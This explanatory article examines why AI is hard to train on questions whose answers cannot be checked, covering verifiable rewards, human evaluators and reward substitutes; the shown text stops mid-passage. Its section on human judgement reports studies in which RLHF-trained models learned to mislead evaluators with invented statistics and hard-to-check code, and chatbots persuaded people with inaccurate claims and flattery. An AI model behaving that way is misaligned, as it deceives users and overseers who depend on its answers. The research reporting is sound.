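# Trust in machine answers to questions that cannot be verified

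## Which questions cannot be checked, and why is that a problem for machine learning?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to data, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its best-known products today are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions in ordinary prose. Some questions are checkable, meaning that anyone can easily mark the answer right or wrong, as with a sum or a piece of computer code that can be tested. A question is hard to check when the person who must rely on the answer has no easy way to tell whether it is right. This depends on the person as well as the question, since an eye surgeon can spot mistakes in medical advice that a patient would miss.

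Many kinds of question are hard to check, such as whether to have laser eye surgery, whether a policy will have reduced poverty by 2060, whether it is wrong to eat animals, and whether the next AI model is safe to release.

The surgery question comes from *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a 2019 talk by Ought, a non-profit lab that studied how people could delegate difficult thinking to machines. Someone who wears glasses asks two experts about LASIK, a type of laser eye surgery. One advises against it, saying the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. The other recommends it, saying it will save enough money and time over ten years to pay for itself. The patient doesn't know enough about LASIK or the experts to tell which advice to follow.

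Ought used the case to separate closed tasks from open-ended ones, where working out what it means to do well is a large part of the job. It is easy to see who won a game of Go, whether a company's revenue rose, or whether Bob paid for a book. It is much harder to say whether someone has designed a great board game, whether the company has created more value for society, or whether the book will help Bob. Ought warned that developers will substitute a closed task for the open-ended one they care about. Facebook's news feed, for example, could optimise the time people spent on the page, so it kept them scrolling whether or not they saw anything of value.

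### Four reasons why an answer resists checking

"Open-ended" covers several difficulties, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The simplest is that the outcome comes too late or is too expensive to observe. *Science and trans-science*, by the physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972), introduced the term "trans-science" for questions of fact that people can state in scientific terms but scientists cannot answer. One of his examples concerned low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate in mice. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies accepted at the time, would raise the rate by 0.5%. An experimenter would need about 8 billion mice to detect that rise directly at the 95% confidence level, and 195 million at the 60% level. Rare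 disasters pose the same problem. Engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at around one in ten million per reactor per year, and testing that figure directly would require running about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

The poverty question has this difficulty too, and waiting won't fully settle it. Anyone alive in 2060 can look up the poverty rate, but nobody will see what the rate would have been without the policy. Weinberg doubted that social scientists would ever predict such things as precisely as physicists do, because people vary, act consciously, and together produce events that happen only once.

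Some questions about an AI model are dangerous to check, because the test may cause the harm it is meant to detect. Charlie Griffin, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. His colleagues Bowkis, Buhl and others (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that developers cannot put a powerful model in a position to do serious damage and then wait to see whether it does.

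In other cases somebody knows the answer, but the person asking does not. That person can still check the answer to some tasks, because checking is easier than solving. A Sudoku may take half an hour to fill in and a minute to verify. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which tested language models as both solvers and checkers, found that Sudoku and some other puzzles were easier to check than to solve, but that checking the product of two matrices (grids of numbers) took essentially the same knowledge as computing it. Factual recall is also hard to check this way, since a reader who doesn't know when a treaty was signed cannot tell the right date from a wrong one just by reading it. The patient with two opinions on LASIK is in much the same position. Ought noted that people go to experts because experts have more knowledge, context or capacity, and that this same gap stops them from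 checking the experts' work.

Other questions cannot be checked until someone decides what a good answer would be. The advice on surgery depends on how much this patient dislikes glasses and fears a complication. Poverty might mean an income below a fixed line, or an income far below the national average. Calling something "safe to release" requires deciding how much risk of how much harm is tolerable. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) applies this point to invention, arguing that AI has advanced fastest in fields with easy, automated checks, such as code and theorem proving, while in open-ended work designing the check becomes part of the problem.

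Lastly, some questions may have no fact that settles them. Weinberg counted questions of value as trans-scientific for this reason, even those that arise within science, such as which field deserves funding. The ethics of eating animals looks like the clearest case among the four, although philosophers who believe in moral facts would dispute that, and the question has factual parts, such as what a hen can feel. Disagreement of this kind limits any automatic checker. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no fixed checker can be perfectly accurate on a task where people's verdicts irreducibly differ. For example, if 70 raters out of 100 accept an answer and 30 reject it, a checker that returns one verdict will contradict at least 30 of them.

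Weinberg's category drew an objection soon after he published it. A letter to *Minerva*, the journal in which his essay appeared, argued under the same title, *Science and Trans-Science*, that he had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The objection seems right, and it applies to the four questions too. Money and better instruments can shorten a wait or replace a missing expert. They do little for a dispute about values. Most real questions combine several of the obstacles:

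| Question | Outcome late, costly or dangerous to observe | Only an expert can judge | Someone must first define success | Perhaps no fact to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should I have laser eye surgery? | Yes: some benefits take ten years to add up | Yes | Yes: it depends on the patient's preferences | In part: the risks are facts, the weights are not |
| Will this policy have reduced poverty by 2060? | Yes: decades, and no view of the world without the policy | In part: experts cannot see the outcome either | Yes: measures of poverty compete | No, given a measure of poverty |
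| Is it wrong to eat animals? | No outcome would settle it | Disputed: perhaps nobody is a moral expert | Yes | Disputed |
| Is the next AI model safe to release? | Yes: the test could cause the harm | Yes, and experts also struggle | Yes: someone must set the tolerable risk | No, given a limit on risk |

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Researchers in AI safety often use another scale, which sorts tasks by how well people can judge the results. Bowkis and colleagues, following the researcher Jan Leike, call its two ends crisp and fuzzy. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Hardly anyone could write down a rule for recognising a bus in a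 photograph, but people recognise buses very well.

The troublesome cases are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A developer can collect many verdicts so that judges' random errors cancel, but more verdicts do not correct a bias that the judges share.

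Even random error is a problem. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of research proposals in AI safety, with experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with that key 77% of the time. It looked for cases on which people agreed, so agreement on proposals picked at random is probably lower.

None of the four questions is crisp. Bowkis and colleagues place the safety of an AI model firmly among the hard-to-supervise tasks, because researchers must infer it from indirect signs such as honesty tests. The question about animals is harder to place, because calling human judgement on it systematically flawed would require a record of the right answers.

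### What each stage of training needs

Developers build a language model in stages. The first, usually called pretraining, requires an enormous body of text, from which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes this stage as maximizing the sum, over every position in the text, of log P(next token | all the tokens before it). If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 scores about −0.1 for that word, while a model that gave it 0.01 scores about −4.6. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring these scores closer to zero.

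Training a model to predict the next word requires only text, because the text itself shows which word comes next. There is plenty of text about LASIK and eating meat, but the model learns what people write, and a model that has learned this well can argue for or against the surgery with equal fluency.

The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on pairs of an instruction and a good response, so that it becomes more likely to produce such responses (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). Developers who want a model to reason step by step also include the reasoning in the examples. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), for instance, trains on triples of question, rationale and answer. This stage requires a person who can write a good answer, or at least recognise one. An economist can write a polished paragraph about poverty in 2060, but nobody can say whether it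 belongs among the good examples. A model that imitates it learns to sound like an expert without any assurance of being right.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives a score for each, called a reward. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Where an answer key exists, the score can come from an automatic check, and developers call this kind of score a verifiable reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open language model, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". In the common version, a program extracts the final answer from the model's response, compares it with the key, and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

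Such a crude signal works because the model can try many times. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is roughly 1 − e^(−pk). A model that solves a problem only 5% of the time therefore has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. The successful attempt can be identified with the answer key and reinforced in training, even if no human ever demonstrated that solution. The same model can write 100 answers to the surgery question just as quickly, and one may be excellent, but there is no key to identify it. Selecting answers with an approximate judge would still help somewhat, because it raises the expected quality of the output, but it does not guarantee that the output is correct (*Rubric Curriculum RL*, 2026).

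Such rough judgements usually come from human ratings. People rank several of the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings and uses those predictions to score new answers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains the procedure plainly. Developers could easily collect ratings for all four questions, but they lack a reason to believe that the answers people prefer are the better ones.

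Verifiable rewards have mattered most to recent progress. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), called training on them the major new stage to emerge in 2025. He said it gave so much capability for the money that it took up computing power meant for pretraining and produced most of that year's gains. But *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as confined to domains such as mathematics and code, where a reliable checker exists.

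### The verifier's law

Jason Wei, another AI researcher, turned this dependence into a rule. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five conditions. The table applies them to the surgery question and to a small maths problem: how many three-digit numbers are multiples of 7? (The answer is 128.)

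| Wei's condition | The maths problem | The surgery question |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Met | Half met: people can agree on complication rates, but not on how to weigh them |
| Fast to verify: a few seconds per answer | Met: compare one number with the key | Not met: years |
| Scalable: many answers checked at once | Met: thousands | Not met: each patient lives through one choice |
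| Low noise: the check tracks quality closely | Nearly met: a lucky guess also earns the reward | Not met: a sensible decision can end in a rare complication, and a reckless one can turn out well |
| Continuous reward: easy to rank many answers by quality | Not met by one answer, but the average over many attempts gives a graded score | Weakly met: patients can rate their satisfaction, though not with the choice they did not make |

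In a remark that Willison also quotes, Karpathy similarly said that a task suits this sort of training if the learner can start over, make many attempts and receive a reward for each. Treating a patient does not meet the first condition, because the patient cannot start over.

Wei points out that people can make answers easier to check by doing work beforehand, such as writing an answer key for a maths contest or a thorough set of tests for a program. A developer might try the same with surgery, using one surgeon's recommendations as the answer key. Checks would then be instant, but they would measure agreement with that surgeon, and whether the surgeon advises well would be as hard to check as before. Wei's own example of something hard to check is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test.

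"Law" is too strong a word. Wei gives no unit for measuring verifiability, so "proportional" is a figure of speech. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones meet the first four conditions. But he also remarks that a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular. We can therefore learn a lot from the record about checkable tasks, but very little about other tasks.

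Writing fits poorly with a strict reading of the law, because language models have become good writers even though essays have no answer key and readers disagree about them. Bowkis and colleagues explain this by classing writing as fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people can tell good prose from bad well enough for their ratings to work as a training signal. If they are right, the lack of an answer key does not by itself prevent a model from learning a task, and the prospects for the surgery question depend heavily on whether patients, or anyone else, can tell good advice from bad before the results are known.

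## Can people tell a good answer from a bad one when they cannot check it?

Researchers can measure how well people judge answers by choosing questions that have an answer key and hiding the key from the judges. A judge is then in much the same position as the patient with two opinions on LASIK, except that the researchers can check whether the judge was right. People may do somewhat better or worse on questions that have no key, but those who accept bad arguments about a passage in front of them are unlikely to spot bad arguments about poverty in 2060.

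### What happens when a model trains on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human ratings, makes its answers better or only makes them look better.

The study used two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had already settled the right answers. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write tests. Evaluators earned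 more for correct verdicts, and they did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One had learned from people's verdicts on the same kind of argument, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare chatbots' answers. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. Evaluators in a pilot study had relied on about that many simple tests. The programming result therefore comes from training on an imitation of human approval.

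| Task and reward | Answers that evaluators approved | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after training | Verdicts that were mistaken, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings from the same task | Up 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, ratings from Chatbot Arena | Up 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | Up 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

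The answers barely improved. The evaluators on the reading task started out only a little better than chance (a 50% error rate), and in one case they ended up worse than chance.

The trained models' mistakes were harder to catch. The untrained reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which exposed the mistake. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one example it made up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators thought of. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the answer key itself. Those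 models gave more correct answers, and their mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the problem. The surgery question has no answer key, so a developer who wants to train a model on it would have to use the faulty kind of reward.

The experiment is two years old and used models with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which was small even then. Wen and colleagues did not vary the judges' skill and gave them only a few minutes. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to current systems.

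### What people go by when they cannot check

Length may make an answer more convincing. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people were more confident in a model's answer when the explanation was longer, even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) took dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. They also disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different reasons for the same score.

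Training in a subject does not always stop people from accepting wrong answers. *Human-AI Interaction* (2026) asked students to judge chatbots' answers to problems about digital circuits. Across seven questions, 68% of the students' judgements labelled a wrong answer as correct. The students most often picked GPT as the model with the right answer, although Gemini came closer to the official solutions. It was a small classroom study, but the students could have checked the answers by working through the circuits.

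In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can learn which adviser to ignore. They used two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, which were so hard that students in a trial run got only 47% right. Participants discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each. Some chatbots always argued for the correct answer and others for the wrong one.

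When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two chatbots as equally persuasive. Participants relied heavily on the chatbot from the start, and relied on it less only after they saw it make mistakes.

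Arguing for the truth gave a chatbot little advantage, helping only when the participant was already very confident about the answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to success. The study used questions that people find difficult and told the chatbots which side to argue, so it shows how people respond to bad advice rather than how often chatbots give it. But the surgery question closely resembles the condition without feedback, because the patient chooses once and learns the outcome long after the conversation has ended.

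### Persuasive answers and accurate ones

Political questions are a harder test, because most have no established correct answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to persuade nearly 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. The researchers also graded the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the chatbots' claims, with the help of a model that could search the web and whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

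Telling the model to provide facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. It moved opinions 27% further than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible, but it also made the models less accurate. When a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o followed that instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the set-ups the researchers identified as the most persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

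Training produced a smaller version of the same trade-off. The researchers built a reward model to predict how far each reply would shift someone's opinion, and used it to choose from at least 12 candidate replies. In the open models they had trained for conversation, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

False claims don't seem to have been persuasive in themselves. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded no more people. More likely, a model makes more mistakes when it packs more claims into a conversation, and listeners are persuaded by the number of claims without noticing the mistakes.

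A second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It compared AI systems with people who had a record of winning arguments, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and were paid to research them, but the AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching.

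Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated with whether listeners felt the speaker had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect). Listeners felt they had learned as much from the false claims as from the accurate ones.

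Changing your mind about a policy isn't an error, so these studies cannot show that the listeners ended up with worse opinions. AI's effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. But somebody with a search engine could have caught every false claim the studies counted, and listeners had no such help during the conversation. Claims about poverty in 2060 would be harder to catch.

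### Do experts do better?

Experts know more than patients or survey participants, but knowledge alone does not guarantee good judgement. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had reached opposite views of experts. Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Klein studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the signs an expert sees predict what will happen, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those signs through long practice with feedback. Firefighting broadly meets both conditions. Kahneman and Klein thought that stock prices and long-range political events fail the first, so no amount of experience helps in predicting them. They added that an expert's feeling of certainty is a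 poor guide to whether the intuition is right.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

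The surgery question partly meets these conditions, and the other three hard-to-check questions mostly don't. Eyes heal in fairly regular ways, and a surgeon who follows up patients learns how often complications occur. But the surgeon rarely learns whether the people who kept their glasses would have been happier without them. Nobody has observed both what happened over forty years under a policy and what would have happened without it. Moral philosophers never see an outcome that proves them right about eating animals. People who assess AI models get some feedback, but each model differs from the last, and when a release causes no harm, the reason may only be luck.

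Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to quick intuition. Experts can also work slowly, write out their reasons and check one another, but some of the answers they produce this way for tests of AI models are still disputed. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that specialists wrote to test these models. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI for science, estimated that 29% of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions conflicted with published research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key gave oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably not a gas and hardly counts as part of the Earth. It blamed the review process, which did not require reviewers to check an answer fully if that would take more than five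 minutes. The exam's organisers did their own review and put the rate of expert disagreement lower, at about 15% of the public questions.

Mathematicians had similar trouble with FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems belonging to Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch's corrected edition, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. Specialists had written them, and they had definite answers. The errors came to light because other people could rework the problems, which nobody could do with a surgeon's recommendations.

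### Proofs that arrive faster than readers can check them

Correctness can be hard to establish without expert review even in mathematics, which should be the easiest field to check because a proof contains every step of the argument. OpenAI noted this in February 2026, when it published *Our First Proof submissions*, its attempts at ten research-level problems. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts about 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026), far more than experts could review quickly. An unreleased model had written them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI withdrew three within a day because a sign error had ruined one argument and two other papers depended on it. It revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

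The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Experts usually need months or years to review a major result, as International Business Times noted in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

A computer can do some of the reviewing. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in the programming language Lean, and software then checks every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, which leaves more than 200 that people must read. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. The papers are also hard to read, and Melissa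 Lee of Monash University said that a colleague could not understand the one on a favourite problem.

Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, but not that the file describes the problem mathematicians were asking about. Suppose a theorem concerns every number with a certain property, and a mistake in the definition means no number has it. The theorem is then trivially true, and Lean will accept it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

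OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, had a different kind of mismatch. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written paper, as Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution, so the mistake is probably not fatal. But anyone who read the paper to understand the verified proof was reading a different argument.

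### Is recognising good work easier than producing it?

Many AI researchers would reply that people can judge a system's answers without being as capable as the system. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, argued in a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, that evaluation is easier than generation. Sports fans can see who is winning without being able to play. Shoppers can compare phones they could never build, and reviewers can assess a research paper in far less time than it took to write.

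The claim holds for Sudoku, for programs with thorough tests, for proofs in Lean once someone has confirmed that the statement is the right one, and, to a useful degree, for prose. But Leike's examples come with outside feedback. A match has a scoreboard, and the owner of a bad phone soon notices its faults. Jones and colleagues found that people learned whom to believe only when they got this kind of feedback.

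Rejecting a long argument is also easier than confirming it. One sign error is enough to reject a proof, but accepting it means going through every line. OpenAI says it has a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and a committee of five physicists is holding it back until they are convinced it is correct. Advice on surgery is even harder to confirm, because its most serious fault may be a risk the adviser left out, which the patient will not find by reading more carefully.

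The bigger problem is that training a model on a judge's ratings can make the judge worse at spotting the model's errors. Wen's evaluators accepted 41% of the reading model's wrong answers before it was trained on ratings like theirs, and 65% afterward. A judge who easily spots bad work by people who were not trying to get it past them may therefore do much worse against a model trained to win their approval.

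Wen's study also contains the best evidence for Leike's side. The people who wrote the answer key for the reading task settled the answers by reading the same passages as the evaluators, but with no time limit. Much of the evaluators' trouble may therefore have come from having only three minutes, and methods such as breaking a judgement into parts or staging a debate might help a judge do more in the same time. These methods help most when the material contains the answer. A patient could study the two opinions on LASIK for a month and still not know how the next ten years would go.

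## What can stand in for missing examples and missing rewards?

To train a model on the surgery question, a developer needs either good answers for it to copy or a way to score the answers it writes. Nobody has a trusted source of either. Nearly all the substitutes researchers have tried rely on judgement, whether from a surgeon's written advice, a rater's preference or another model's assessment.

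### Copying what people write

The simplest substitute for a trusted answer is an answer written by an ordinary person. If most people who write about a topic get it right, a model that imitates them may be all a reader needs.

But this kind of training rewards a model for matching what people write, including their errors. Suppose 70 of 100 texts on a topic repeat the same mistake. If a model gives the mistake a probability p, its average training score is 0.7 × log p + 0.3 × log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.7. A model that gave the mistake a probability of only 0.1 would be closer to the truth but would score −1.64 instead of −0.61, so training would push it back towards the common error.

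A model that imitates people can give better answers than the typical person it copies when those people make different mistakes. If 100 surgeons each get a different detail wrong, the most probable answer may contain none of their errors. Imitation doesn't remove a mistake that most of the surgeons make, and it gives no reason to expect answers better than the best ones people already write.

### Predicting careful judgements from quick ones

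A developer could at least train a model to copy people's most careful judgements, but these take a long time to make. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* gives the example of a judgement that takes five hours of research and provides only one training example. Ought and the University of Oxford ran a joint project to find out whether quick judgements could replace most of the slow ones.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people on two tasks. In one, participants judged claims about quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. They gave a probability after 15 seconds and could revise it twice, with up to four minutes in total. In the other, they judged whether politicians' statements were true, and they could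 search the web. They gave a first probability after 30 seconds and again had two chances to revise it, with up to eight minutes in total.

They then trained several prediction methods to guess each person's final, slow judgement. The score was the average squared gap between the guess and the probability the person finally gave, so lower was better. On the quantity questions, always guessing 50% scored 0.138, and the best method scored 0.098. When the researchers hid the slow judgements for 97% of the training cases, the best score was 0.112.

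The apparent trade of a small loss for a large saving is uncertain, because Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset had serious limitations. Slow judgements were less of an improvement on quick ones than they had hoped, so predicting slow judgements from quick ones was not much of a test. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer on each task, which made skill hard to tell from luck. The researchers could not rule out that the best two-thirds of participants on the quantity questions were all equally good. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the methods to learn to predict from a question's wording whether people would find it hard. One of the two best methods pooled everyone's answers to the same question and ignored what the question asked, so it could not make predictions about a question nobody had answered. Today's language models can read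 the questions, so that fault may be fixable. Fixing the other problems would take harder tasks and many more answers from each person.

A rule that always predicted the true answer with complete confidence scored 0.216 at predicting people's judgements on the quantity questions. This was much worse than always guessing 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong. Training a model to predict human judgements therefore penalises it for confidently giving the right answer when people are unsure or wrong.

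Evans and colleagues also make the best case for imitation. They suggest that a system making thousands of careful, human-like judgements per second could exceed human ability. Such a system could read every study of LASIK as carefully as a good doctor reads one, but it would also repeat any mistake that careful doctors share.

### Learning to reason towards a known answer

A written answer seldom includes all the thinking that produced it. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces JEPO, a method that trains a model to supply the missing reasoning. It works with long answers that a program cannot grade by matching them to a reference answer, such as mathematical proofs, since two correct proofs of the same theorem may not share a sentence.

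JEPO trains a model without marking its answers. The model reads a question and writes several chains of reasoning. For each chain, a program calculates the probability that the model would then write the known good answer. Training reinforces the chains that made this answer more probable than the other chains did. It also teaches the model to write the good answer after each chain, much as supervised fine-tuning would.

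The goal is to raise the log of the average probability of the known answer, where the average covers all the chains the model might write. Sampled chains do not give an unbiased estimate of how to improve that quantity directly, so Tang and colleagues raise a lower bound on it. If P is the probability of the known answer after a given chain, then

log(average of P) ≥ average of (log P)

This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, and it holds because the logarithm curve bends downwards. Suppose one chain gives the known answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The log of their average, 0.5, is −0.69, while the average of their logs, −0.11 and −2.30, is −1.20. The two results are equal when every chain gives the same probability. Averaging the probabilities of several chains before taking the log brings the bound closer to the target, and Tang and colleagues found that this generally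 improved the results.

On maths questions with short answers, JEPO did about as well as training on verifiable rewards. On a mixed collection, where a program could match only some of the answers, it did better because it could learn from all of them. On proofs, it beat supervised fine-tuning, as measured by the probability the trained model assigned to the reference proofs. This measure does not show whether the model's own proofs were correct.

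JEPO still needs a good answer to train on. Tang and colleagues call data unverifiable when no reasonably simple automatic procedure can check an answer against the known one, so their "unverifiable" questions do have known answers. A developer could use an economist's essay on poverty in 2060 instead of a proof. JEPO would then train the model to reason toward the essay's conclusion, whether or not the essay was right.

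### Scores from human preferences

People who cannot write a good answer may still be able to say which of two answers is better, and developers can train a reward model to give answers scores that fit these choices. A common formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−D)), where D is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

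A reward model needs many comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, whatever their size. Reward models also tend to learn to respond to superficial features such as length or formatting. And they can only pass on what raters prefer, and Wen's evaluators preferred many wrong answers.

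### Scores from a checklist

A rubric makes the judge's job narrower. The judge checks whether an answer contains particular things and does not have to decide how good it is overall. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data. They had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. Each item had a label, which the researchers turned into a weight: 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a named pitfall. During training, another model judged which items each answer met, and the reward was

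reward = (sum of the weights of the items met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

One question was how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose). The reference answer is to give only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. The table applies a shortened version of the rubric to two invented answers. Answer A contains the calculation and a recommendation of the full 780 mEq. Answer B contains a recommendation of 150 mEq and the reason for it, but no working.

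| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why treatment starts with a partial dose | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the calculation, then adjusts the dose for safety | 0.7 | Half met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
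| Says the acidosis is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | Half met | Not met |
| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| **Reward from a strict judge** | 5.3 in all | 1.7 ÷ 5.3 = 0.32 | 2.6 ÷ 5.3 = 0.49 |
| **Reward from a judge who credits half-met items** | 5.3 in all | 2.7 ÷ 5.3 = 0.51 | 2.6 ÷ 5.3 = 0.49 |

A lenient judge gives the top score to the answer that recommends the harmful dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes more generally how, in a weighted sum, an answer that misses a critical item can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. One alternative is to group related items and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every item in it.

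Gunjal and colleagues tested their models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A model trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's plain ratings from 1 to 10. The best version showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating instead of adding up the items. In a separate comparison on 1,000 of the conversations, the scores were:

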